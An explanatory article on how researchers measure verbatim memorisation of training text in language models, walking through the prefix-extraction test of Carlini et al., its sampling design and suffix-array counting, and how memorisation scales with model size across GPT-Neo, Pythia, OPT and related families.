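# Measuring how much training text a language model can reproduce: the method of Carlini et al. (ICLR 2023) and its later uses

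## What it means for a language model to memorise text

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, and most of what it then produces is new wording. But given the right opening, it can reproduce some of its training data exactly, such as a software licence, a news report, a page of a novel or a stranger's telephone number. Researchers call this memorisation, and for years they could prove that it happened but not say how much of it there was. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) proposed measuring it by giving the model the opening of a training passage and checking whether it writes the next stretch exactly. The paper appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2023.

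### From a prompt to a continuation

A model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are usually a word or part of a word. The text a user supplies is the prompt. Training settles a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and from these and the prompt the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, give the example of "The dog barked at the": the model may assign "cat" a higher probability than "chair" or "moon". Software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole continuation is therefore a product, with each token's probability depending on everything before it:

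Pr(y₁ … yₙ | prompt) = Pr(y₁ | prompt) × Pr(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × … × Pr(yₙ | prompt, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

The rule for picking a token is separate from the model. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so the same prompt gives the same output, except when differences in hardware or numerical precision occasionally change which token is most probable. Random sampling draws each token in proportion to its probability, so the same prompt can lead to "Harry Potter" on one run and "Harry Truman" on the next. A common variant, top-k sampling, draws only from the k most probable tokens.

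Whether a model can reproduce a passage can depend heavily on whether it uses greedy decoding or random sampling. Suppose that each correct token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 0.6. Each is then the most likely token, so greedy decoding reproduces the passage every time. Random sampling would reproduce it with probability 0.6⁵⁰, or roughly once in 120 billion attempts. If each token had a probability of 0.99, the chance under random sampling would rise to about 60%.

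### Why some passages come back word for word

Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the training text, token by token. Taken literally, this objective rewards complete memorisation, because a model would get the best possible score by putting all its probability on the token that followed each opening in the data. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) make this point in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* and explain why many specialists had still expected little copying. The data sets are huge, developers often train on them for only one pass, and models predict their training text hardly better, on average, than text they have never processed. For GPT-2, the OpenAI model they examined, the difference in average loss (the penalty for poor prediction) was only about 10%. But a few passages may have an abnormally low loss without changing the average much,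 and those are the passages the model reproduces verbatim.

When a model has memorised a passage, its probabilities for each next token are sharply peaked. Lemley and Cooper compare this to a loaded die that lands on three 95% of the time. Prompted with the fragment "Mr. and Mrs. Durs", Meta's model Llama 3.1 70B under greedy decoding continues with the text of the first Harry Potter novel. However, the weights contain no file that an engineer could open, and even a model's builders usually cannot say where in it a given passage is stored. Researchers therefore study memorisation through the model's outputs.

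*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memorisation from extraction. Memorisation is a property of the model, meaning that it assigns unusually high probability to a particular training sequence. Extraction means getting that sequence out with a prompt. A model may have memorised a passage that no known prompt retrieves. It may also complete a passage that was never in its training data because the continuation is easy to predict, so a correct completion alone does not prove memorisation.

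Small models can also memorise text. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added a single sentence containing a social security number to 5 MB of financial news and trained a network of about 600,000 parameters, too few to memorise the whole data set. They stopped before further training would have started to harm performance on new text. Given the sentence up to the first few digits of the number, the network supplied the rest. In their experiments, such memorisation began long before the models reached their best performance, and stopping training sooner did not prevent it. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the Pythia models, whose developers published snapshots from throughout training.

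### Privacy, copyright and test scores

Privacy is the most direct problem. GPT-2 wrote out one individual's full name, postal address, email address, telephone number and fax number. This is still a privacy problem even though the details were already on the public web, because the person had posted them as the contact for a software project and a model can reproduce them in any conversation. The same attack recovered text that had since disappeared from the pages it came from. The potential harm is greater when the training data is private. Google's Smart Compose, for example, which suggests how to finish a sentence in an email, learned from the messages of millions of users.

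Lemley and Cooper count more than one hundred pending copyright lawsuits over generative AI. Most concern training, but since November 2025 courts have also had to consider whether a model is itself a copy of the works it can reproduce. A Munich court held that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of song lyrics, while an English court held the opposite about the image generator Stable Diffusion. American courts had not faced the question by mid-2026. If a model is a copy, duplicating it could infringe copyright even if nobody ever prompts it for the work. Lemley, who has represented defendants in some of these cases, and Cooper expect courts to find a copy only where extraction is straightforward, which would make the method of measuring extraction legally relevant.

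Memorisation can also make test scores less reliable. Developers compare models on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers, and many of these are on the web. If the questions were in the training data, a right answer may come from recall rather than reasoning. Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, place this problem among the basic questions about training data. Wang and Komatsuzaki (2021), in *GPT-J-6B*, warned alongside their own model's results that nobody had removed test questions from its training set.

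### Four earlier definitions

By 2022 researchers had several valid formal definitions of memorisation, but each required too much computation or was too narrow to measure how much ordinary text an ordinary large model had memorised.

**Exposure** comes from *The Secret Sharer*. The tester plants a random string, known as a canary, in the training data, for instance "The random number is 281265017". After training, the tester ranks it by probability among all the strings that could have filled the same slot:

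exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank of the planted string)

Nine random digits give a billion candidates, so exposure runs from 0 to about 30, and each halving of the rank adds one. In Smart Compose, even a canary planted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, which made it about a thousand times more likely than a random alternative but still an improbable output. Computing an exact rank requires the probability of every candidate, but researchers can estimate the rank by fitting a curve to a sample. The method also covers only strings that someone planted before training. The model may not write even a top-ranked string. In the nine-digit example, the canary ranked first and began with 2, but the most likely first digit was 0. Researchers still use exposure, and *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) repeats the caution that it measures rank, not the probability of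 recovery.

**k-eidetic memorisation**, a definition from the GPT-2 attack, applies to natural text. A string is k-eidetic memorised if some prompt makes the model produce it and it occurs in at most k training documents. Cases with a small k are the worrying ones, since it is unsurprising for a model to reproduce a licence that appears on thousands of web pages. The count ignores repeats within a document, so a string that appears 300 times on a single page and nowhere else still has k = 1. Testing for k-eidetic memorisation doesn't require retraining the model, but it is difficult to find a prompt that works among an unlimited number and to search the training data for the string.

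**Counterfactual memorisation**, as defined in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021), is a model's average accuracy in predicting a document's tokens when the document was in the training data, minus the average when it was not. Text that many documents share scores low, because removing one copy changes little. Boilerplate reports on stock options scored about 0.04, while an old news bulletin in capital letters scored 0.65. This definition comes closest of the four to what people ordinarily mean by memorising a particular document, but measuring it takes a great deal of computation. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models for each data set, each on a random quarter of the documents, which was feasible only because the models were small, at about 112 million parameters.

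**Differential privacy** is a guarantee about the training procedure. It requires that adding or removing any one example change the probability of any outcome of training by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. The usual method limits how far each example can move the weights and adds random noise. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) reported a modest loss of efficiency and quality, but six years later the ICLR paper still described training that was slow and required a lot of compute, and models that performed poorly. A more recent result partly supports the ICLR paper's assessment. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, trained a one-billion-parameter model with ε of at most 2 and detected no memorisation in it, but it performed about as well as non-private models from some five years earlier. The guarantee also covers one example at a time, so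 it protects poorly against memorisation of text that recurs in many examples.

### From proof of existence to a measure of amount

The GPT-2 attack was the best evidence available from a large model, but it could not measure the total amount of memorised text because it checked only a small selection of the model's output. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated 600,000 samples of 256 tokens each. They then ranked the samples by signs of memorisation, such as a high probability under GPT-2 for text that a standard file-compression program could not shrink much. They took 1,800 candidates from the top of these rankings, searched for them on the web by hand, and asked OpenAI to check them against the training data, which the company had never released. They found 604 distinct memorised examples, including 46 with the names of private individuals and 32 with contact details.

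Six hundred examples from 40 GB of text show that memorisation happens, but they are nearly useless for estimating how much. The paper called the figure an "extremely loose lower bound". The team would have found more examples if it had inspected more candidates or used better prompts. For example, GPT-2 under greedy decoding gave 25 correct digits of π when prompted with "3.14159" and 799 when prompted with "pi is 3.14159".

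Later papers give different figures for the share of the training data that the attack recovered. The ICLR paper gives 0.00000015%, while *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) gives about 0.00001%, nearly seventy times as much. Counting all 604 samples at full length would give roughly half a megabyte, or 0.001%. These differences are small compared with the ICLR paper's result for a different model, which was at least 1% of the training set. Nasr and colleagues traced most of the gap between such figures to verification, because attacks had extracted far more training text than anyone could confirm by hand.

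A public training set removes that obstacle. It also supplies the prompts, since the tester can give the model the true opening of a passage and compare the output with the true continuation. Few models had published training data in 2022, and the ICLR paper relied mainly on a family from EleutherAI, a research group that releases its models openly. The *GPT-Neo* series has three sizes, with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. The ICLR paper also treats *GPT-J*, which has 6 billion, as a member of the GPT-Neo family. All four models were trained on the same data, so differences between them are largely due to size.

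That data set is the Pile. Gao, Biderman and colleagues assembled it from 22 sources and published it with the code that built it (*The Pile*, 2021). Its size is 825 GiB, which later papers usually round or relabel as 800 or 825 GB. Filtered web pages are the largest part, at 227 GiB, followed by pirated and other books from a collection called Books3 (101 GiB), program code from GitHub (95 GiB) and biomedical articles (90 GiB). The smallest part is an archive of emails from the energy company Enron, at under 1 GiB. Gao and colleagues removed many duplicate documents but not all of them. Duplicates are undesirable in a training set, but those that remained made it easier to study how repetition affects memorisation.

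## The prefix test and the passages it is run on

The test rests on one short definition, number 3.1 in the ICLR paper by Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022). Take a model f, a string s and a number k. The string s is extractable with k tokens of context from f if there is some string p, k tokens long, that meets two conditions:

- the training data of f contains p followed immediately by s;
- f writes s under greedy decoding when given p as its prompt.

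Here p is the prefix and s is the suffix. Later papers call the test discoverable extraction. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), which presents a framework for privacy audits, describes it as the most widely used measure of memorisation in both industry and academia.

### One passage by hand

Suppose a training set contains the sentence "The harbour café opens at seven and serves kippers until noon", and every word is one token. With k = 5, the prefix is "The harbour café opens at" and the suffix is the remaining six words. The table gives invented probabilities for a model at each step.

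| Step | Most probable token | Second choice | True token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | seven (0.62) | eight (0.20) | seven |
| 2 | and (0.41) | every (0.22) | and |
| 3 | serves (0.55) | closes (0.30) | serves |
| 4 | kippers (0.38) | breakfast (0.35) | kippers |
| 5 | until (0.71) | and (0.10) | until |
| 6 | noon (0.83) | ten (0.06) | noon |

The model's top choice is right at all six steps, so the suffix is extractable with five tokens of context. Only the ranking counts, so it doesn't matter that "kippers" beat "breakfast" by just 0.03 while "noon" had a wide lead. If "breakfast" had ranked above "kippers", the model would have written "seven and serves breakfast" and failed, even if it had then got "until noon" right.

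A model's output matches the true text until its first mistake, so, ties aside, a suffix passes if and only if the model ranks every true token first given the true tokens before it. A tester can check this without generating any text by running the whole passage through the model once and reading off the rankings.

The result holds only for this value of k. Given just "opens at", the same model might continue with "nine", because its training data contains many other opening hours. The suffix would then be extractable with five tokens of context but not with two.

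The definition requires only that some prefix from the training data works. If two guidebooks had printed "seven and serves kippers until noon" after different openings, success with either opening would be enough. A tester normally tries only the prefix that came with the sampled passage, so the test may record a failure where the definition allows a success.

### Why fifty tokens

The definition does not say how long s must be. A one-word suffix such as "noon" would often pass even if the sentence were not in the model's training data, so Carlini and colleagues fixed the suffix at 50 tokens. In the GPT-Neo training data, 50 tokens average 127 characters or 25 words, which is longer than a typical English sentence.

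*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper with four of the same authors, gives a fuller argument for the number. Lee and colleagues were looking for copied text in training sets and had to decide how long a shared string must be to count as a copy. They plotted how often a string of each length also appeared elsewhere in the same data set. Matches shorter than 10 tokens were common, and the curve bent at 10. When they read through matches of 25 tokens, they found no false positives. They then doubled that length to 50 to leave a wide margin.

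That argument is about coincidences between two documents. A model might still predict a 50-token sequence that was not in its training data, and Cooper and colleagues measured how often this happens. They gave OLMo 2 32B, whose training corpus is public, 50-token prefixes from 5,000 Wikipedia passages in its training data and from 5,000 passages in articles dated after its training data ended. With 10-token suffixes, it completed 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the newer ones, which is the false-positive rate. About a quarter of the apparent extraction could therefore have been ordinary prediction. With 50-token suffixes, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the second figure came from a single passage whose text turned out to be in the training data.

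So a 50-token match is good evidence of memorisation. But lengthening the suffix from 10 to 50 tokens also cut the measured extraction rate to a tenth, and rates for different suffix lengths are therefore not comparable. This matters because most studies use sequences of either 50 or 32 tokens, usually with greedy decoding, according to the survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024). The 32-token studies often speak of "k-extractable" text. In some of them, such as *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024), k is the length of both the prefix and the suffix, whereas in Definition 3.1 it is the length of the prefix alone.

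### Exact matches and near misses

Scoring a greedy output requires no judgement. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) expresses success formally as the equality of two strings. Even a trivial difference therefore counts as a complete failure. For example, Carlini and colleagues tested a passage from the Apache software licence that occurs 5,526 times in the Pile. GPT-J continued it with the right words but failed because it added an extra pair of slashes, which mark a comment in program code.

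In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) scored each output from the Pythia models by the share of its 32 tokens that matched the true suffix position by position. They had assumed that a model has a roughly constant chance of getting each further token right, so high scores should become steadily rarer. Instead they found a large spike at exactly 1. Complete recall is therefore a distinct group of cases, which makes the exact-match rule less arbitrary than it looks. But the score doesn't reliably show how many outputs fall just short, because one inserted token shifts everything after it. The licence passage with the extra slashes would have scored badly too.

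### Would another decoding method find more?

Greedy decoding needs only one output per passage, but it does not always find the most probable continuation as a whole. In the café sentence, suppose that the fourth step had gone the other way, with "breakfast" at 0.38 and "kippers" at 0.35. Suppose also that after "breakfast" the model was unsure of itself and gave its best next two words probabilities of 0.4 and 0.5. The last three words would then have these probabilities:

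with "breakfast": 0.38 × 0.4 × 0.5 ≈ 0.08

with "kippers": 0.35 × 0.71 × 0.83 ≈ 0.21

The true ending is more than twice as probable, but greedy decoding misses it because it cannot go back after choosing "breakfast". Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several partial continuations, or beams. At each step it extends all of them and keeps the most probable. Two beams would be enough here, since the search would keep both words at the fourth step.

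Carlini and colleagues repeated their test using beam search with 100 beams instead of greedy decoding. The extraction rate rose by just under 2 percentage points on average and by 5.6 at most. The two methods produced the same output only 45% of the time, so they must have differed mainly on passages that neither reproduced. Greedy decoding finds nearly all the well-memorised text that beam search finds.

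Carlini et al. did not test random sampling because it tends to produce novel text, and they wanted to find as much memorised text as possible. But Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) later showed in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* that repeated random sampling recovers passages that a single greedy output misses.

### Would another answer key find more?

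The choice of what to compare the output with matters much more, because a prefix may have several continuations in the training data. Suppose some pages say that the harbour café opens at seven and others say that it opens at eight. A model that writes "eight" from memory fails the test if the tester happened to draw a passage that says "seven".

Carlini and colleagues therefore tried a looser rule, which accepts any output that, together with its prefix, occurs anywhere in the training data. For passages with 100 repetitions, the share of outputs counted as copies rose from 15.8% to 32.6%, so the stricter rule had missed about half of them. The gap was widest at 2,200 repetitions, at 28.4 percentage points. A likely reason is that much heavily repeated text comes from templates, which have many variants with the same opening.

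Carlini et al. still used the stricter rule for their main results, because the looser one means searching 800 GB of text for hundreds of thousands of outputs. That would have required far more computing and made the study harder to repeat. The paper's extraction rates are therefore conservative, especially for heavily repeated text.

### A measurement for whoever holds the corpus

The prefix comes from the training data, so only someone with that data can run the test as defined. An outsider who wants a stranger's telephone number seldom knows the exact 50 tokens that come before it. The GPT-2 attack had to work without such prefixes, and Carlini and colleagues describe their setting as a worst case that no practical attack could reproduce. An extraction rate of 10% is therefore closer to an audit result, which a developer can produce for its own model before release, and does not mean that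 an attacker could recover 10% of the passages.

Published text is the exception, because anyone who owns a novel has all its prefixes and can run the same test on it without access to the rest of the corpus.

### Why nobody tests everything

Ideally, the tester would try every passage in the training set. Carlini and colleagues estimated that testing all 800 GB would take over 30 GPU-years, because GPT-J could generate about one 100-token output per second on a V100, a data-centre GPU of the time. This estimate looks conservative. At 127 characters per 50 tokens, 800 GB is about 315 billion tokens, or some 3 billion separate 100-token passages. Testing them at one per second would take a single V100 about a century for one model and one prefix length.

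Running the test on a whole training set still takes a lot of compute, even with faster hardware and better software. Biderman and colleagues wanted to test seven snapshots of each model. They noted that running text through a model takes about a third as much compute as training on it, so testing all seven in full would have taken more compute than training the models. They instead used only the first 64 tokens of each 2,048-token training sequence, with 32 as the prefix and 32 as the suffix. This covers up to 146 million sequences but only about 3% of the tokens. They published a list of the memorised sequences, and *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* compares that list with a random 3% of the Pile to see how memorised text differs from ordinary text.

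Carlini and colleagues had to settle for testing roughly 50,000 passages at a time, at most 0.02% of the training data.

### What a uniform sample can and cannot show

The obvious way to choose the passages is at random, with every position in the corpus equally likely. This is the right sample for measuring how much a model has memorised, because the share of passages that pass is an estimate of the share of the whole corpus that would pass.

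A random sample of the training data is nearly useless for studying repetition, because heavily repeated passages make up a tiny part of the data. For example, Lee and colleagues grouped near-identical documents in C4, a large collection of web pages, into clusters. They found 1.8 million clusters of two documents but only 280 with more than 5,000, though one had 250,933.

If 1,000 different passages each occur 800 times in the Pile, they account for 800,000 of its roughly 315 billion starting positions. A uniform sample of 100,000 positions would include about 0.25 of these positions on average, so most such samples would include none. Uniform sampling at that size therefore can't show how often a model reproduces text with 800 copies.

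### Equal numbers from every band

Carlini and colleagues therefore built a second, duplication-normalised sample. They divided passages into bands by how often they occur in the training data and drew 1,000 from each band. Band n runs from 2^(n/4) to 2^((n+1)/4) occurrences, so each boundary is about 19% above the previous one.

| n | Lower limit | Upper limit | Occurrences in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
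| 8 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 4 |
| 11 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 7 or 8 |
| 26 | 90.5 | 107.6 | 91 to 107 |
| 38 | 724.1 | 861.1 | 725 to 861 |

They continued upwards until a band had fewer than 1,000 passages. (This rule can't be applied literally to the lowest bands, since some are empty. For example, no whole number lies between 2^(5/4) and 2^(6/4), or about 2.4 and 2.8.) They did this separately for passages of 50, 100, 150 and so on up to 500 tokens. Each length yielded about 50,000 passages, for a total of about half a million.

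In every passage, the last 50 tokens are the suffix and the rest is the prefix. A 50-token passage leaves no prefix, so the prefixes run from 50 to 450 tokens. Hayes and colleagues, among others, later gave a range of 50 to 500, which seems to be the length of the whole passage.

### Counting repetitions with a suffix array

To fill the bands, the team had to know how often each passage occurs. A plain search reads the entire 800 GB for every count, which is too slow for thousands of passages, so they used a suffix array, building on the work of Lee and colleagues. "Suffix" has a different meaning here. It refers to everything from a given position to the end of the text.

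Lee and colleagues illustrate the idea with the word "banana". It has six suffixes, one for each starting letter, and the first step is to sort them alphabetically:

| Place in the list | Suffix | Starting position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 6 |
| 2 | ana | 4 |
| 3 | anana | 2 |
| 4 | banana | 1 |
| 5 | na | 5 |
| 6 | nana | 3 |

The suffix array is the last column: 6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3. A program does not need to store the suffixes themselves, because it can look each one up from its position.

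Sorting puts all suffixes with the same beginning next to each other. Every occurrence of "an" in the word starts a suffix, so the two neighbouring entries "ana" and "anana" show that "an" occurs twice. Likewise, the first three entries begin with "a", so "a" occurs three times. The number of times any string occurs is the number of entries that begin with it.

A program can then find all strings of length k that occur between N and M times in one pass down the list. At the first entry of each run, it checks that the entry N − 1 places further down begins with the same k characters and that the entry M places further down does not. For two-letter strings that occur exactly twice in "banana", this finds "an" and "na". With tokens in place of letters and k = 100, the same procedure finds every 100-token passage that occurs, say, 91 to 107 times.

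The array is large but practical to build. Lee and colleagues built one for C4, which is 350 GB, in under 12 hours on a machine with 96 processor cores. The array took up 1.5 TB.

A suffix array counts only exact copies of the whole passage, prefix included, so a passage with a low count may still have a suffix that is far more common in the training data. For example, GPT-J correctly completed a passage that occurs just three times in the Pile. The passage begins with a notice about JavaScript on the Boston Consulting Group's website and continues into a standard equal-opportunity statement that many employers use.

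### How precise is one band?

If a model reproduces a share p of the passages in a band, the standard error of the estimate from 1,000 independent draws is

√(p(1 − p) / 1,000)

With 1,000 passages, the standard error of the measured rate is largest when the rate is 50%. It is then 1.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about 3.1 points either way. At 15.8%, the rate for 100 repetitions under the strict rule, the margin is 2.3 points. If a model reproduces none of the 1,000 passages, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

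A single band is thus precise enough to show that the looser rule, with its 32.6%, makes a real difference, but too imprecise to confirm small differences between neighbouring bands. With rates near 50%, two bands could differ by 4 points by chance. Trends across many bands are much more reliable than the change from one band to the next.

The calculation also assumes that the 1,000 passages are unrelated, which is doubtful in the upper bands. Text with thousands of copies tends to come from a limited number of templates, each of which can supply many passages. Carlini and colleagues were surprised by how many of the heavily repeated passages that GPT-J failed to reproduce came from slightly different pages about hiring dumpsters. Where a few templates dominate a band, the true margin of error is wider than the formula gives.

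### Two samples, two different rates

The same model gets very different rates on the two samples because they contain different proportions of rare and common passages. The following invented figures illustrate the effect.

| Copies in the training data | Passages reproduced | Share of uniform sample | Share of normalised sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 2% | 97% | one third |
| Tens | 20% | 2.5% | one third |
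| Hundreds | 60% | 0.5% | one third |

On the uniform sample, the model's extraction rate is 0.97 × 2% + 0.025 × 20% + 0.005 × 60%, or 2.7%. On the normalised sample, the same model's rate is the plain average of the three bands' rates, or 27%. A researcher could convert one rate into the other by weighting each band by its true share of the corpus, but not without knowing those shares.

The ICLR paper states, confusingly, that "33% of training sequences" are extractable from GPT-J with 50 tokens of context. The figure is a third of the normalised sample, not of the Pile. In that sample, a passage with 800 copies is as likely to appear as one with four. Most of the paper's rates come from this sample and are best read as comparisons between models, repetition counts or prompt lengths.

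### Where "at least 1% of the Pile" comes from

To estimate the total, Carlini and colleagues drew a uniform random sample of 100,000 passages (elsewhere the paper gives 50,000 as the usual sample size). They used passage lengths of 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 tokens and again tested the last 50 tokens of each passage.

The 1% figure rests on the longest passages, with prefixes of 950 tokens. GPT-J reproduced nearly 7% of the suffixes, and the smallest GPT-Neo model 4%. Some of these would have been predictable to any good model, so the team ran the same prompts through GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on other data. It completed 2%. Even if GPT-J also completed every one of those, subtraction leaves

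7% − 2% = 5%

of passages that GPT-J reproduced and GPT-2 XL did not. If the two models' successes overlapped less, the remainder would be larger.

Carlini et al. claim only 1%, well below this. The wide margin is sensible because GPT-2 XL has a quarter of GPT-J's parameters, so some of the five points may come from GPT-J being better at prediction. The result also depends on a very long prefix, and the models reproduced less with shorter ones. Sampling error does not explain the margin, since it is under half a point even if 50,000 passages had to cover all four lengths.

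The 1% is a share of the whole Pile, including repeated text. It corresponds to roughly 8 GB, but a licence that appears 5,000 times is counted 5,000 times. The amount of distinct text that GPT-J could reproduce must be smaller, and the uniform sample cannot show how much smaller.

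## How recall grows with model size

Carlini and colleagues ran the prefix test on all four GPT-Neo models. On the duplication-normalised sample, the extraction rate rose by 19 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. A straight line fitted the results with an R² of 99.8%, so it accounted for almost all the variation between the four models. The 1.3-billion-parameter model reproduced about 40% of the passages. With P for the number of parameters, the line is therefore roughly

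extraction rate (%) ≈ 40 + 19 × log₁₀(P / 1.3 billion)

Doubling the size of a model adds 19 × 0.30, or nearly 6 points. The largest model, at 6 billion parameters, is 48 times the size of the smallest, at 125 million, and for that range the line gives

19 × log₁₀(48) = 19 × 1.68 ≈ 32 points

which takes the rate from about 21% to 53%. GPT-2 models of similar sizes, trained on other data, showed no such rise.

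The slope depends on the sample. On the uniform sample with 950-token prefixes, the same increase in size added only about 3 points.

The line can't go on for ever, because a share cannot exceed 100%. It would reach that point at about 1.9 trillion parameters. An S-shaped (logistic) curve that agrees with the line at 125 million and 6 billion parameters never gets there, yet the two are hard to tell apart over the sizes that Carlini et al. tested:

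| Parameters | Straight line | S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 21% | 21% |
| 1.3 billion | 40% | 39% |
| 2.7 billion | 46% | 45% |
| 6 billion | 53% | 53% |
| 60 billion | 72% | 72% |
| 600 billion | 91% | 86% |
| 6 trillion | 110% | 94% |

Four models are too few to show where the bend begins. The true ceiling is also below 100%, because some prefixes have several continuations in the training data and greedy decoding can reproduce only one of them.

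### Which passages a larger model adds

When a model reproduces a passage, larger models usually reproduce it too, but not always. Carlini and colleagues found this by counting the passages that one model reproduced and another missed. From smallest to largest, the models reproduced 4,812, 10,391, 12,148 and 14,792 passages. The table compares the models in pairs.

| Pair of models | Reproduced by both | Only by the smaller | Only by the larger |
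|---|---|---|---|
| 125M and 1.3B | 4,484 | 328 | 5,907 |
| 125M and 2.7B | 4,517 | 295 | 7,631 |
| 125M and 6B | 4,519 | 293 | 10,273 |
| 1.3B and 2.7B | 9,186 | 1,205 | 2,962 |
| 1.3B and 6B | 9,390 | 1,001 | 5,402 |
| 2.7B and 6B | 10,722 | 1,426 | 4,070 |

A larger model can fail to reproduce passages that a smaller one reproduces. The 6B model missed 293 of the 4,812 passages that the smallest model reproduced (6%) and 1,426 of the 12,148 that the 2.7B model reproduced (12%).

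Some of these misses may only reflect the strict scoring rule. Carlini et al. therefore also looked for passages that only one model reproduced, where the other models' outputs did not follow that prompt anywhere in the training data. They found 2,860 such passages for the largest model and 35 for the smallest. In one of the 35, only the smallest model copied a typo that a formatting cut-off had left in the training text.

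When a smaller model fails to reproduce a passage, its output usually stays on the subject. One prompt was a list of quotations that broke off at "A new idea is first". The 6B model completed the remark correctly and credited William James. The 2.7B model began with the right words but then strayed from the original and credited George Bernard Shaw. The 125M model soon began repeating "to be a man of principle".

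Rarer text also makes up a larger share of what larger models memorise. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* separates out memorised passages that have fewer than six copies and do not follow a simple repeating or counting pattern. These made up 4.49% of what the 70-million-parameter Pythia model had memorised and 11.34% of what the 12-billion-parameter model had.

### Can a small model show what a large one will memorise?

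An engineer who is about to train a large model may want to know whether it will memorise certain sensitive passages. Training a small model on the same data first would be a cheap check if the two memorised the same things. Biderman and colleagues tested this on the Pythia models, which all processed the same data in the same order. (They note that the training data of the GPT-Neo models differed slightly between sizes.)

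They measured precision and recall. Precision is the share of the small model's memorised passages that the large model also memorised. Recall here means the share of the large model's memorised passages that the small model also memorised. The table gives their results for Pythia, with the 12-billion-parameter model as the large model. It also gives figures for GPT-Neo, calculated from the counts above with the 6-billion-parameter model as the large model.

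| Smaller model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 96% | 20% |
| Pythia 410M | 94% | 40% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 93% | 55% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 88% | 80% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 94% | 31% |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 90% | 63% |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 88% | 72% |

The two studies used different samples and suffix lengths but found the same pattern. If a small model has memorised a passage, a larger one very probably will too, but if the small model has not, that is only weak evidence that the larger one won't. The engineer needs that evidence to be strong, because a missed warning can mean an expensive model that leaks private data, whereas a false alarm wastes one cheap model.

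Dividing recall by precision gives the size of the small model's memorised set as a fraction of the large model's. By this calculation, Pythia 70M memorised 21% as many passages as Pythia 12B, and Pythia 6.9B memorised 90% as many. From 70M to 12B, the number of memorised passages grew about fivefold while the number of parameters grew 170-fold.

Biderman and colleagues also tried stopping the large model early. After 16% of its training, the 12B model had memorised only half of the passages that it would eventually memorise, and recall passed 80% only after about 72% of training. (An earlier draft gave much higher figures because of an error in the analysis code.) Training the 1.4B model to completion takes about 12% as much compute as training the 12B model and gives a recall of 55%, so it uses less compute than the early snapshot and has slightly better recall. For compute budgets of about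 this size, they recommend training the smallest model that will use up the budget, with the sensitive passages placed early in its data. Even then, the check misses too many of the passages that the large model will memorise to serve as a guarantee.

### The same trend at a far lower level

Model size is a poor guide to recall when the models come from different families. Carlini and colleagues repeated their test on Meta's OPT models with up to 66 billion parameters, but could not get access to the largest, which has 175 billion. Recall again rose with size, as it did for T5, a family trained on a different task. But OPT's rate was orders of magnitude lower than GPT-Neo's. OPT 66B reproduced a smaller share of the Pile than GPT-Neo 125M, which has about one five-hundredth as many parameters.

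OPT's developers trained it on an 800 GB data set that overlaps with the Pile, but they left out parts of the Pile, added many new sources and removed duplicates. Carlini et al. saw two possible explanations. Careful curation and training may have reduced memorisation, or a slight change in the data may have altered which passages the models memorised. If the second explanation is right, OPT may have memorised plenty of text that a test on Pile passages would miss. The team could not tell which was right without OPT's training data.

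Later work avoids this problem by testing each model on its own training data. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026) compared 20 models from six families with open training data, using prefixes and suffixes of 32 tokens. Within each family, the memorisation rate rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size, but rates differed by a factor of up to 100 between families. StarCoder, trained only on program code, reached nearly 10%, while the first generation of OLMo had the lowest rate. The training data and method can therefore change how much a model memorises, as well as which text it memorises. This makes it more plausible that curation explains the OPT result, but does not prove it, because much of the gap between these families comes from the kind of text they were trained on, and code is easy to memorise.

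The rise within a family may also level off. In Chen and colleagues' sample, Pythia 6.9B reproduced 10,531 passages and Pythia 12B reproduced 10,647, an increase of only 1%. The precision and recall figures from Biderman and colleagues imply an increase of about 11% for the same step. The 11% figure is the better estimate for the Pile because Biderman and colleagues covered the start of every training sequence. Chen and colleagues drew equal numbers of passages from large and small sources and left out the copyrighted sources.

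### Varying parameters and training data separately

Models from different families differ in training data and training method as well as size. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, in all four combinations. They inserted the same book passages, biographies and test questions into each data set, each a fixed number of times from 1 to 256.

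With the same number of copies, the 8B model memorised more than the 1B model on every task, and its memorisation was measurable from fewer copies. But on nearly all tasks, memorisation rose more slowly with the number of copies when the model trained on more data (500 billion tokens). Wei and colleagues conclude that memorisation depends on how frequent a text is relative to the whole training set. Two model sizes and two data sets are enough to establish the direction of both effects, but not to work out how much extra data would cancel the effect of a given increase in model size.

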